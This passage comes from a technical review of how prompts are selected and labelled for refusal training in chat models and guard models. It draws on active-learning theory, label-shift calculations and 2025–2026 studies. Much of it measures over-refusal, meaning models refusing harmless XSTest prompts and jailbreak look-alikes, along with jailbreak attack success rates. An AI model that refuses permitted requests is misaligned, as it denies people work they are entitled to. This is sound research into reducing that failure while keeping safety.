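The smoothed error rate depends on the same average. When the parameters change slightly, only prompts in the band can change the error rate. Raising their scores removes errors on prompts that the model should refuse and adds errors on prompts that it should answer. The gradient of Zᵣ is therefore a negative constant times the average of y∇S in the band. Both gradients are multiples of this average, and η is their ratio.

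This equation requires a smooth score, bounded data and a loss that is exactly linear near zero. A smoothed hinge loss, the kind used in support vector machines, is linear there. The logistic loss is not, but the resulting error vanishes quickly as the band narrows. The equation doesn't require a linear model or a convex loss, so it would still describe the average gradient on the next selected prompt for a neural network with a smooth score.

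The results about where the loop ends up need stronger assumptions: a convex loss and a penalty on large parameters that grows at least as fast as n^(2/3), where n is the number of labels. Under these assumptions, Mussmann and Liang prove that the loop converges to a stationary point of Zᵣ, where its gradient is zero. Their bound on the squared gradient shrinks only with the logarithm of the ratio of total labels to starting labels, so raising that ratio from 10 to 100 halves the bound. These guarantees don't apply to fine-tuning a chat model, because the loss isn't convex and developers add labels in large batches.

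### Unequal mistakes

Even the boundary with the lowest possible error rate could be unacceptable to a safety team, because Z counts every mistake equally and weights each kind of request by how often it occurs. If self-harm makes up 0.04% of prompts, as in the sample that Markov and colleagues examined, answering every harmful request of that kind adds only 0.04 percentage points to a model's error rate.

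Lewis and Gale set out the standard rule for when some errors are worse than others: choose the response with the lower expected loss. If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1. Prompts with a probability near 0.5 are then well inside the refusal region, so a loop that collects them wastes its budget on prompts far from the refusal boundary.

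Selecting prompts with a predicted probability of harm near 0.1 would, in theory, largely fix this. The logistic loss there has a slope of 0.9 for harmful prompts and 0.1 for harmless ones, matching the nine-to-one ratio of the costs. If the reasoning behind Mussmann and Liang's equation extends to this case, the loop would then reduce the cost-weighted error rate. That extension is an inference from their derivation, and it assumes the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

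### Four clusters and four final boundaries

A convex surrogate loss has no poor local minima, so with enough randomly selected labeled examples, every run learns about the same boundary. But the error rate can have several local minima, and uncertainty selection can settle in any of them. At such a boundary, any small change raises the error rate, even though a better boundary exists elsewhere.

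Mussmann and Liang show this with a two-dimensional simulation. The data form four round clusters of different sizes, two from each class, and no straight line separates the classes. Each of the four locally best lines misclassifies one cluster, with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Mussmann and Liang started each run with one labelled point from each class and trained a logistic model.

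Runs of uncertainty selection ended at all four error rates, depending on the two starting points. Random selection led to an error rate of about 20%, because the line with the lowest logistic loss is not the line with the fewest mistakes. Uncertainty selection made half as many mistakes as random selection with a lucky start and twice as many with the worst start.

Both the missed cluster and the improvement over random selection therefore result from the loop ignoring confident mistakes. The loop can reach 10% by leaving a small cluster misclassified that no line could fit anyway, but it can also leave the largest cluster misclassified and stay at 40%. Mussmann and Liang explain Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example in the same way, as a loop stuck in a local minimum.

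It is uncertain how often this kind of trade-off would arise in a chat model. The four outcomes exist because a straight line cannot classify all four clusters correctly. A model that could bend its boundary around each cluster would not have to misclassify any of them. Mussmann and Liang note that when the model can match the true label probabilities, the parameters that minimise the log loss are also a local minimum of the error rate. The two objectives then no longer conflict, so data selection loses its opportunity to beat training on a fully labelled pool, though it might still reach the same boundary with fewer labels. Farquhar and colleagues add another possible benefit for flexible networks, which is that sampling bias can offset overfitting bias.

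### Twenty-two datasets and the starting set

Some favourable cases came from outside simulations. Besides Lewis and Gale's result on headlines, Mussmann and Liang cite a support vector machine that performed better on a well-chosen subset than on all the data, and a training method that improved results by emphasising uncertain points. To find out how common such cases are, they ran uncertainty selection with logistic regression on 22 public datasets.

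They cut each dataset to 7,000 training points and 3,000 test points. They tried 13 sizes of starting set, from two random points up to all 7,000, and ran each size ten times on each dataset, making 2,860 runs in total. A run ended when the model found no more points near its boundary, or when it kept selecting the same point. They then compared the final error rate with that of a model trained on the full dataset.

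In some runs, uncertainty selection beat the fully trained model, and on one dataset its results varied widely, with some better and some worse than that model's. But on most datasets, uncertainty selection had a higher average error rate than random selection for most sizes of starting set. The evidence therefore suggests that the bias can help, but does not support expecting it to.

These experiments measured where the loop ends, and Mussmann and Liang explicitly set aside how quickly it gets there. A developer who can afford labels for only 5% of a pool cannot choose the fully trained model. For that developer, a boundary slightly worse than the fully trained model's might still be better than what a random sample of the same size would produce, but the results on the 22 datasets don't show whether it is.

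They do show that both the average error rate and the variation between runs fell sharply as the starting set grew. Many active learning experiments start with a single point per class, but Mussmann and Liang argue for considerably more. Their theory suggests that the starting set should grow at least in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the label budget. That expression equals 100 for a budget of 1,000 labels and about 464 for 10,000, but the theory gives only the rate of growth, not the actual size of the set.

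Lewis and Gale had seen the same dependence with their three starting headlines. When those headlines were badly unrepresentative of the topic, the loop took a long time to start finding other relevant ones. In several topics, the standard deviation of the final F1 score across runs was at least 10% of the average.

A good random starting set for refusal training requires many labels because some harms are rare. A developer needs about 300 random labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one example from a group that makes up 1% of prompts, and about 7,500 for a group that makes up 0.04%. Safety teams would probably have to add examples of rare harms by hand, which improves coverage of the harms they already know about.

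Unlike the simulation, a chat model doesn't start from two random points. It starts with what it learned in pretraining, and an earlier round of safety training may already have put most of the boundary roughly in the right place. If so, the nearest local minimum is likely to be a good one, and the worst cases in the simulation are too pessimistic. But the model also starts with any confident errors it learned from that earlier training.

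### Selection rules that leave every prompt a chance

Mussmann and Liang's rule excludes every prompt outside the band from labelling. A softer rule can favour uncertain prompts while still giving every prompt some chance of selection.

*Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (2023) centres on the equivalent loss, which is the loss that an uncertainty selection loop in effect minimises. For common uncertainty scores, including entropy and least confidence, this loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that a model flexible enough to minimise it separately for every prompt would give each prompt its more probable label. As with covariate shift generally, selection changes how much a prompt counts but not the best response to it. This protects only a flexible model.

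The softer rule provides this protection only while the chance of selection stays above zero. If a developer selected prompts with probability proportional to entropy, a prompt with a refusal probability of 0.02 would be about one-seventh as likely to get a label as one at 0.5. The loop would still select some prompts from a large group of this kind fairly soon.

Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, proved that a soft rule can reach the right boundary from any start. They study linear classifiers on a stream of examples and label each example with probability

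1 / (1 + μ|s|)

where s is the model's score and μ controls how strongly the rule favours the boundary. With μ = 4, an example exactly on the boundary always gets a label, and one with a score of 4 or −4 gets a label about 6% of the time. The classifier takes one training step after each label, using the squared hinge loss.

The paper's main theorem assumes that some linear boundary classifies every example correctly with a margin. The error rate is then at most a constant divided by n, the number of examples seen, whether labelled or not. Training on every label gives the same 1/n rate. The theorem therefore shows that a developer can skip many labels and keep this rate, but not that selection lowers the error for a given number of examples seen. Once μ is large, the constant grows roughly with the square of μ, so the guarantee weakens as the rule becomes stricter. The theorem gives no guarantee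 for a rule that labels only the most uncertain examples.

The proof works because the loss compensates for how rarely confident mistakes are labelled. With the squared hinge loss, the training step grows in proportion to how wrong the score is, so each labelled confident mistake moves the model a long way. When μ = 4, the product of the chance of labelling a confidently wrong example and the size of the resulting step never falls below a quarter of its value on the boundary.

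Chat models train on a loss more like the logistic one, whose slope never exceeds 1. Under the same rule, a mistake with a score of −4 would have about a ninth of the expected effect of a boundary example, and its effect would approach zero as the model's confidence increased. A soft rule would still correct such mistakes eventually, but this proof puts no limit on how long that might take.

Raj and Bach also allow for noise, which they define as the share η of examples that even the best classifier gets wrong or classifies with too small a margin. (This η is unrelated to the one in Mussmann and Liang's equation.) The same 1/n rate holds if η is small, but a larger η adds an error proportional to η to the bound, and more data does not remove it. Disagreement between annotators about borderline prompts is a form of noise and is common in refusal data.

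In the main simulation, with 200 features and μ = 4, the rule selected about 40,000 of 200,000 examples for labeling. A classifier trained on these did better than one trained on the first 40,000 examples in the stream, and about as well as one trained on all 200,000. Uncertainty selection also had a lower error rate for the same number of labels on two real datasets, Covertype and a letter recognition task. The fivefold saving in the simulation is far smaller than the 500-fold saving Lewis and Gale reported in some cases, but here the comparison with random labels is fair and the classes are not extremely rare.

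Raj and Bach say that Mussmann and Liang's work lacks a proper convergence analysis, partly because the error rate is not convex. Their theorem avoids local minima by assuming that a perfect linear boundary exists, which rules out the four clusters. The two results are compatible. Softer selection is safe when the model can represent the boundary and labels are mostly consistent, while strict selection with a limited model can reach a good or bad solution depending on where it starts.

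### A few hundred expert labels for unsafe ads

The most relevant modern evidence comes from Krause and Chang, whose work on unsafe ads at Google used language models instead of simple classifiers. A language model first labels a large set of ads from a written description of the policy, without any fine-tuning. Krause and Chang then cluster the ads it marked as violations separately from those it marked as benign. They look for places where clusters of the two kinds overlap, and send experts pairs of nearly identical ads with opposite labels from there. If there are too many pairs, they prefer those that cover more of the space. They fine-tune the model on some of the expert labels, keep the rest for evaluation, and repeat the process.

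They tested two small versions of Google's Gemini model on an easier and a harder task. The scores are Cohen's kappa between the model and the experts:

| | About 100,000 crowd labels | A few hundred expert labels near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | .36 | .56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | .23 | .38 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | .24 | .25 |
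| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | .13 | .13 |

The training sets near the boundary held only about 400 labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, yet the larger model's agreement with experts rose by 55–65%. Krause and Chang report that production systems with larger models have used up to 10,000 times less data while keeping or improving quality.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing ads near the boundary, because the labels were also better and the class balance changed. Crowd workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of only .59 on the easier task and .41 on the harder one, well below the agreement among the experts. Krause and Chang measured the crowd workers' agreement on the selected ads, which are unusually difficult, so the crowd labels for ordinary ads were probably better than these figures suggest. About 5% of the crowd-labelled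 ads were violations, compared with about 40% of the expert-labelled ads.

Two additional training sets would separate these effects. Experts could label a few hundred randomly chosen ads to measure the effect of better labels alone, and crowd workers could label the pairs near the boundary to measure the effect of selection alone. Krause and Chang report neither, but they say that labels need a kappa above about .8 to outperform crowd labels reliably, so selection near the boundary was evidently not enough by itself.

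The choice of test ads also favours the models trained near the boundary. The kappa scores come from ads that the same process selected, so they measure performance on confusing cases. A model could have become worse at classifying ordinary ads without any effect on these scores. A missed cluster wouldn't show up in the scores either, because experts see a group of unsafe ads that the first model marks as benign only if a cluster of suspected violations overlaps with it. Spreading the pairs across many regions reduces redundancy, but only among regions where the model already shows some confusion.

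The smaller model gained almost nothing from the same combination of selected examples, expert labels and better class balance, which limits the claim further. Its agreement with the experts was low whichever labels it learned from, which suggests that it was too weak to use the distinctions they made. But it did no worse with a few hundred labels than with 100,000, so the process still saved a great deal of labelling. The larger model improved, but it still agreed with the experts much less than they agreed with one another, and all four models stopped improving before they reached that level.

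## The view that labels and class balance matter more than the selection rule

Krause and Chang changed the selection rule, the quality of the labels and the share of violations together, so the selection rule may have contributed little to their results. On this view, a refusal boundary depends mainly on how much of the training data is harmful, how many refusals it contains and how good the labels are. The boundary would be much the same whichever rule was used to pick the prompts. Part of the argument is a short calculation, and the rest comes mostly from experiments on guard models and chat models in 2025 and 2026.

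### How the harmful share changes a score

Suppose that a share π of the training examples is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt x is harmful are

P(harmful | x) / P(benign | x) = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | benign)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor compares how common x is among harmful prompts with how common it is among benign ones. Under label shift this factor stays the same, because each class keeps its own distribution of prompts. If the harmful share goes from π to π′, the log-odds therefore change by

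Δ = log[π′ / (1 − π′)] − log[π / (1 − π)]

Δ does not depend on x, so the log-odds of every prompt move by the same amount.

Take a rise in the harmful share from 3.4% to 40%, two figures from real moderation data. The odds go from 0.035 to 0.667, which is a factor of about 19, and Δ is 2.9. The effect on individual prompts depends on where they start:

| Chance of harm when 3.4% of examples are harmful | Score after training with 40% harmful |
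|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

A model that refuses prompts it rates as more than 50% likely to be harmful would now refuse every prompt with more than about a 5% actual chance of being harmful. Most of the newly refused prompts would be harmless, since each had less than a 50% chance of being harmful.

The ranking of prompts stays the same, so the operator of a guard model can undo the shift by raising the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.95, though an ordinary chat model has no τ to adjust. Lowering τ to 0.1, which *SEA-SafeguardBench* found to be about the best value for two guard models, has the same effect as multiplying the odds of harm by nine.

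All of this assumes that the model reproduces the odds in its training data, which requires a flexible model, plenty of examples, and a particular kind of selection.

### Selection that depends on the label

For any selection rule, the log-odds at a prompt x shift by

log[ P(selected | x, harmful) / P(selected | x, benign) ]

Uncertainty selection depends only on the prompt, as Zadrozny's condition requires. A given prompt is therefore equally likely to be selected whether its label is harmful or benign, so selection doesn't change the odds that it is harmful. A selection loop could raise the harmful share from 3.4% to 40% without changing these odds for any prompt, because it would do so by collecting more prompts that were already likely to be harmful.

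The factor of 19 therefore applies only when selection depends on the label. A developer would cause such a shift by discarding benign examples to balance the classes or by copying each harmful example several times.

Adding extra copies of known errors can make a model worse on both sides of the refusal boundary, even when every label is correct. Suppose a team includes 19 copies of every example that the current model got wrong and one copy of every other example. Among prompts the model answered, the errors are all harmful, so the odds of harm rise by a factor of 19. Among prompts it refused, the errors are all harmless, so the odds of harm fall by the same factor. An answered prompt with a 5% chance of harm and a refused prompt with a 95% chance both end up near 50%.

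Chat-model developers often take harmful prompts from one source and ordinary instructions from another, so they can set the harmful share freely. Changing that share is close to a pure label shift. Sometimes developers reuse a ratio from earlier work. *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset for reducing over-refusal, for example, mixed 12,000 general examples with 1,300 of its own, following an earlier 90:10 ratio.

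### Guard models trained on skewed mixtures

In its technical report on the guard model Qwen3Guard, Qwen (2025) compared a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples with one that had twice the proportion of safe examples. Training on the second set made the model more permissive, and it changed its label for some borderline test prompts from unsafe to safe.

Training on two safe examples for every unsafe one halves the odds of harm that the model assigns, compared with balanced training, so only prompts that the balanced model gave a 50% to 67% chance of being harmful should switch from unsafe to safe. Qwen does not report how many switched, but its description, "certain borderline test samples", roughly fits this calculation.

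The team then used this effect to find more examples for Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", which few examples in the training data carried. Unlike "safe" and "unsafe", this label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. Qwen split the data into two halves and trained a strict and a loose model on each, using different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked the examples they disagreed on as controversial. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped clean up the labels.

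By the same calculation, the mixtures determine the width of the controversial band. If the strict model's data had two unsafe examples for every safe one, and the loose model's data had the reverse, the odds would differ by a factor of four, and the models would disagree about prompts with a chance of harm between one third and two thirds. More lopsided mixtures would make more prompts controversial. Qwen chose its ratios by looking at the most conservative and most permissive results on validation data.

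Qwen's description contradicts itself about which mixture produced which model. In it, the strict model is trained on extra safe examples and the loose model on extra unsafe ones, yet the strict model "tends to predict Unsafe". That is the opposite of the team's preliminary result. The diagram's caption doesn't resolve this, since it mentions only "reweighted samples". The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two names, because under label shift, extra unsafe examples should make a model stricter.

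The finished model's scores also suggest how much the labelling policy matters. Operators can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without changing the model. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on OpenAI's moderation benchmark it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The annotators of the two benchmarks evidently used different thresholds for unsafe content. By comparison, when Qwen picks the better mode for each benchmark, going from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one raises the average English prompt score only from 88.1 to 90.0.

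Qwen's results show that changing the class balance moves a guard model's boundary in the predicted direction. They can't show that class balance matters more than the selection rule, because Qwen did not compare selection rules.

### The amount of refusal data

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison for chat models because it varied both the number of safety examples and the rule for choosing them. The study fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from a safety dataset of 2,483. One rule chose examples at random. Others chose evenly across categories of harm or preferred examples typical of each category. Some versions also limited the choice to refusals of harmful requests.

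Pham and colleagues scored the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). They also measured how often prompts strengthened with attack techniques drew an unsafe response. In the table, the balanced rule is the one that combines even coverage of categories with refusals only:

| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced refusals |
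|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Increasing the number of random examples from 50 to 1,000 lowered the harm score by 1.59. The largest gap between random selection and any other rule at the same size was 0.45, from a single run with 100 examples, and the gaps were small by 500. If random selection improves steadily between 150 and 250 examples, it would need about 205 to match 150 balanced refusals on either measure. Saving a quarter of the labels is worthwhile, but adding a few hundred examples had a much larger effect.

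As the number of safety examples grew, the gains in safety became smaller and the models refused noticeably more of XSTest's safe prompts. Pham and colleagues conclude that a small, well-chosen set is better than a large one, and note that earlier work found the same rise in over-refusal.

The label-shift calculation would predict this result. Raising the number of safety examples from 50 to 1,000 beside a fixed 20,000 instructions multiplies the odds by 20, almost exactly as in the worked example. But the experiment changed both the amount of refusal data and its share of the training set. Separating the two effects would require training on 1,000 safety examples with 400,000 ordinary ones, which would keep the share the same as with 50. The calculation is also less reliable here than for a guard model, because ordinary instruction sets contain few harmless prompts that sound dangerous,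 and those are the prompts whose odds are in question.

The experiment did not test uncertainty selection. None of its selection rules depended on how the model currently responds to a prompt, which turns out to be important.

### When the label is a paragraph

A chat model's label is a whole response, rather than the single word used for a guard model, and its wording can also shift the boundary. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed only the responses. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version, each safety response opened with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained the reason. In another, they cut the stock refusal and kept the explanation.

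This cut raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model fully answered, from 39% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49% to 75% for Mistral-7B. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose slightly but stayed low. On one benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, it went from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. Resistance to jailbreaks stayed about the same.

The details of the explanation also mattered. Llama answered 80% of the safe prompts when the explanation named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), compared with 66% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". Even moving the stock refusal from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim think that the model comes to associate a stock phrase repeated across hundreds of examples with surface features of the prompts, such as the word "shoot", while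 a specific explanation ties the response to what the user wants. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) similarly reports that false refusals fell steadily as a larger share of the safety data included reflection on why a request is or isn't safe.

This strongly supports the view's claim about labels. The share of safe prompts answered nearly doubled even though the selection rule, the number of examples and the class balance stayed the same. The harmful share was 20% in every version, so it doesn't determine a chat model's boundary by itself.

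Outright mistakes in the responses are another problem. The dataset that Pham and colleagues drew on contains a request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, paired with a response that begins "No, robbery is illegal". The request is harmless, but a model trained on this pair learns to refuse it, regardless of how the prompt was selected.

### Why uncertain prompts attract contested labels

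If a share p of annotators would call a prompt harmful, two annotators chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5 and under 10% when p is 0.05. Majority votes help little when annotators are closely divided. If 60% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, a vote of three raters, as in ShieldGemma, goes against the majority opinion 35% of the time. If 95% consider it harmful, this happens 0.7% of the time.

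A well-calibrated model is unsure about roughly the same prompts that annotators disagree on, so uncertainty selection picks many of them. In the earlier pool with 10% borderline prompts, if 20% of the labels on borderline prompts and 1% of the labels on easy ones are wrong, random selection would produce a training set with 2.9% wrong labels. A loop that selects four borderline prompts for every easy one would raise that to 16.2%.

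Those errors move the boundary if annotators make them more often in one direction than the other. If annotators mislabel harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate, the model's scores move towards 0.5 but still cross 0.5 at the same point. Suppose instead that cautious annotators mark 30% of the harmless borderline prompts as harmful. A prompt with a true probability p of being harmful then gets a harmful label with probability p + 0.3(1 − p), which reaches 0.5 when p is only 0.29. The model will therefore refuse some prompts that are more likely to be harmless than harmful. Collecting more labels near the boundary averages out random errors but reinforces a bias that annotators share.

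Qwen's method links uncertainty to contested policy fairly explicitly. It defines examples as controversial when models disagree about them, so a loop that selects prompts by disagreement between models would pick out much the same examples. If the developer then requires a yes-or-no label for each, the label will depend on which policy the annotator had in mind. However, this evidence is somewhat circular, because Qwen's definition doesn't measure disagreement among people.

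Research on preference training often treats closeness as a sign of an unreliable label. There, the usual model of a choice between two responses is

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are reward scores for the preferred and the rejected response, and σ is the logistic curve. When the gap is small, the choice is close to a coin toss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) therefore proposes softening the labels of such pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked public preference datasets against an independent reward model and found that, in most categories of task, the model disagreed with the recorded preference in a non-negligible portion of pairs.

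### Questions that models could not learn

Uncertain examples can be bad training data for reasons other than noise. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, studied active learning for answering questions about images. They tried eight selection methods, including least confidence, entropy and BALD, with five models and four datasets. None of the methods consistently beat random selection, and some did worse. The models are long out of date, but the study looked unusually closely at why selection failed.

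To find out why, they trained a model on a whole dataset and recorded its confidence in each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence started low and stayed low. The selection methods picked many of these examples early and moved to easier ones only when few were left. Random selection picked the low-confidence examples in proportion to their share of the dataset.

Karamcheti and colleagues note that labelling errors were too rare to account for this. They examined 100 of the hard examples from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. In one dataset, the questions required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it. In the other, they needed several steps of reasoning or were underspecified, like "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. When the team removed half of the pool, mostly hard examples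 like these, active learning needed a third to half as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less.

Most of the uncertain examples here were labelled correctly, but the models couldn't learn from them. The underspecified questions resemble requests in refusal data whose right response depends on who is asking and why. Current models can read text in images with little difficulty, but a more capable model still lacks facts that are missing from the prompt. Removing examples was only a diagnostic in this experiment, because the team needed labels for the entire pool to decide which ones to remove.

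### Difficult examples in preference training

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found something similar in chat models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To measure difficulty, they trained reference models on half of the data and computed the loss on each pair in the other half. The difficulty ranking was consistent, with different models learning the examples in much the same order whatever the random seed.

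Leaving out the hardest 40–50% of pairs improved all four models tested, on two datasets. On one standard comparison against GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral-7B's win rate was 12.5% after training on all the pairs and 28.9% after training on the easier half. Llama-3-8B's win rate went from 15.5% to 25.3%.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether bad labels were the cause. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, and two standard remedies for noise changed the win rates by less than a percentage point. They concluded that the hard examples exceeded the models' capacity. This is supported by their finding that the best proportion of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

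The reversal test is weak evidence against contested labels. Reversing the labels would have helped if most of the hard pairs had the wrong label. But if people were split on those pairs and the recorded preference was random, about half of the labels would be wrong both before and after the reversal. The failure of label smoothing, which treats every label as somewhat doubtful, is better evidence, though still indirect. The effect of model size is the most convincing evidence, since a larger model wouldn't make random labels more informative.

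This result is also not about uncertainty selection. Under the loss that Gao and colleagues used, a pair scores 0.69 when the reference model has no preference between the two responses. The loss is higher when the model prefers the response that people rejected, and highest when it does so strongly. The hardest examples are therefore confident disagreements with the label, which an uncertainty score would rank low. If the result carried over to refusals, it would suggest that adding many confident mistakes to a small model's training set is risky. That is far from certain, because the result comes from general preference data.

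Other researchers recommend the opposite for close pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) ranks pairs by the gap between the implicit rewards a trained model gives the two responses, and keeps those with the smallest gaps because they are the most informative. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) takes the middle position that ambiguous pairs are useful if the training method accounts for their difficulty.

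### Selection changes the balance and the noise

One objection to this view is that the selection rule itself affects the labels and class balance. If the model is well calibrated, selecting prompts with scores near 0.5 will produce a training set that is about half harmful, whatever the share in the pool. It will also collect more contested labels. The harmful share rose in both Markov and colleagues' moderation data and Krause and Chang's expert-labelled ads. Neither team isolated the effect of uncertainty selection, but it is hard to see how such a rule could leave the class balance unchanged.

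The reply is correct about the training set, but the effect on the refusal boundary is less direct. When selecting on the prompt raises the share of harmful examples, the odds of refusal for any particular prompt do not change. The higher share can still matter in a small or briefly trained model, where refusals spread to similar harmless prompts, as Lu and colleagues observed.

Developers who notice the imbalance can also introduce an error if they correct it by label. Suppose a selection loop has produced a set that is half harmful, and the developer removes harmful examples until they make up only 3.4% of the set, to match the pool. The selection had not shifted the odds that a given request is harmful, but the correction divides them by 28. A borderline request with a 90% chance of being harmful would now score 24%, and the model would answer it.

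One experiment is a harder problem for this view because the choice of prompts still mattered when class balance, amount of data and labels were all the same. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that lose some of their safety training when fine-tuned for another task. They sorted harmful prompts by whether the model refused or answered them, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models tested, training on the prompts the model had answered made later attacks less successful than training on those it already refused.

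They then replaced this two-way split with a finer score. For each harmful prompt, they measured how much closer the model's internal state was to that of a typical refusal when it processed a safe response than when it processed its own. They selected the prompts with the largest differences. When safety examples made up only 1% of the data, the average attack success rate for Llama3-8B-Instruct over seven tasks was 13.7% with this selection, compared with 59.2% with the same number of random examples.

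That is a much bigger difference than Pham and colleagues found between any two rules, probably because none of their rules depended on the model's existing behaviour. A model with earlier safety training already refuses many randomly chosen prompts, so it learns little from those examples. Attack success rates don't measure whether the better-defended model also refuses more harmless requests, which could well happen when all the added examples are refusals.

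The *DataRx* result contradicts the claim that the selection rule hardly matters, but it doesn't support uncertainty selection either. The *DataRx* score selects harmful requests that the model currently answers, including those it answers with complete confidence, which an uncertainty score would select last.

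## Whether training on borderline prompts raises or lowers over-refusal

If labels on borderline prompts make the refusal boundary more accurate, a model trained on them should refuse fewer harmless prompts. If those labels are mostly refusals, or if annotators lean towards caution, the model should refuse more harmless prompts.

A direct test would train one copy of a chat model on refusal examples selected by uncertainty and another on the same number of random examples, then measure how often each copy refuses harmful and harmless prompts. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Some researchers have compared difficult jailbreaks with random ones, or harmless prompts near the boundary with random harmless ones. Others have added labels on one side of the boundary and measured the effect on both sides. Each of these experiments can serve as a proxy for part of the direct test.

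Comparisons of other selection rules suggest the effect on over-refusal could be small. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing 30,000 training pairs from a pool of 259,000 safety preference pairs. It tested random choice, clustering, several kinds of score, and its own rule, which favours pairs that push the model in different directions. Llama-3.2-3B refused 16.0% of XSTest's safe prompts after random selection, and between 15.4% and 16.1% with all but one of the other rules. The exception, a rule based on a language model's ratings of quality and complexity, lowered over-refusal to 11.9%. But the same rule left a larger Llama model failing on 31.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 7.0% for random selection.

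None of these rules used uncertainty, and one did nearly the opposite by leaving out the difficult pairs, as Gao and colleagues recommend. That rule increased over-refusal slightly in a small Gemma model, from 24.4% with random selection to 26.9%, and reduced it slightly in Llama-3.2-3B.

### The hardest half of a set of jailbreaks

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, came closest to making the missing comparison. They started with 5,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks, which disguise a request with role-play or a hypothetical story. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the model to be trained and labeled each response as harmful or not by a vote of three guard models. They kept the prompts for which some but not all responses were labeled harmful, which left a pool of 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B.

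They trained one copy of each model on the half of the pool with the highest rate of harmful responses and another copy on a random half. The target response for each prompt was one of the model's own harmless responses and was the same in both halves.

For the 8B model, selecting the most uncertain prompts, those with harmful rates nearest 50%, would have chosen at least 90% of the same prompts as this difficulty ranking. The two methods can differ because a prompt that draws a harmful response 95% of the time is hard but not uncertain. But only 115 of the 1,194 prompts in the hard half had a harmful rate of 80% or more, and all the others were at least as close to 50% as any prompt in the easier half.

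The random half is a weaker approximation of random selection because the pool already excluded 2,607 prompts that never drew a harmful response from the 8B model. Those prompts would make up about half of a truly random sample.

Gupta and colleagues also trained versions in which every harmful prompt alternated with a harmless look-alike, a prompt written in the style of a jailbreak but with a harmless purpose. They tested all the versions on prompts from WildJailbreak, a large collection of both kinds:

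| Training data | Successful attacks, 8B | Successful attacks, 3B | Harmless look-alikes refused, 8B | Harmless look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20.1% | 22.4% | 14.3% |
| Hard half | 2.1% | 1.1% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 91.4% |
| Hard half plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 3.4% | 49.0% | 66.2% |
| Random half plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 6.8% | 30.0% | 52.4% |

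When the training data included look-alikes, the hard half gave both models better protection against attacks but also led to more over-refusal. On a second set of look-alikes, refusal rates were 11 and 18 percentage points higher for the hard half. A more accurate boundary would have reduced both kinds of error, so training on the hard half seems mainly to have made the models stricter about anything resembling a jailbreak. On plain harmless prompts, the hard half led to slightly fewer refusals in the 8B model and somewhat more in the 3B model.

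Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest prompts push a model towards aggressive refusal, while the milder prompts in the random half teach finer distinctions. Another possible explanation is that they selected only the harmful prompts by difficulty. The harmless look-alikes were a random sample of those the model had answered at least once in four attempts, so in the hard version the refusals were concentrated near the boundary but the answers were not. A selection loop drawing on a pool of both kinds of prompt would also have picked harmless prompts that the model was uncertain about.

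Prompt order may also account for some of the difference. The hard version was trained on its prompts from hardest to easiest, while the random version had no such order. Each version was trained only once.

### Harmless prompts close to refusal

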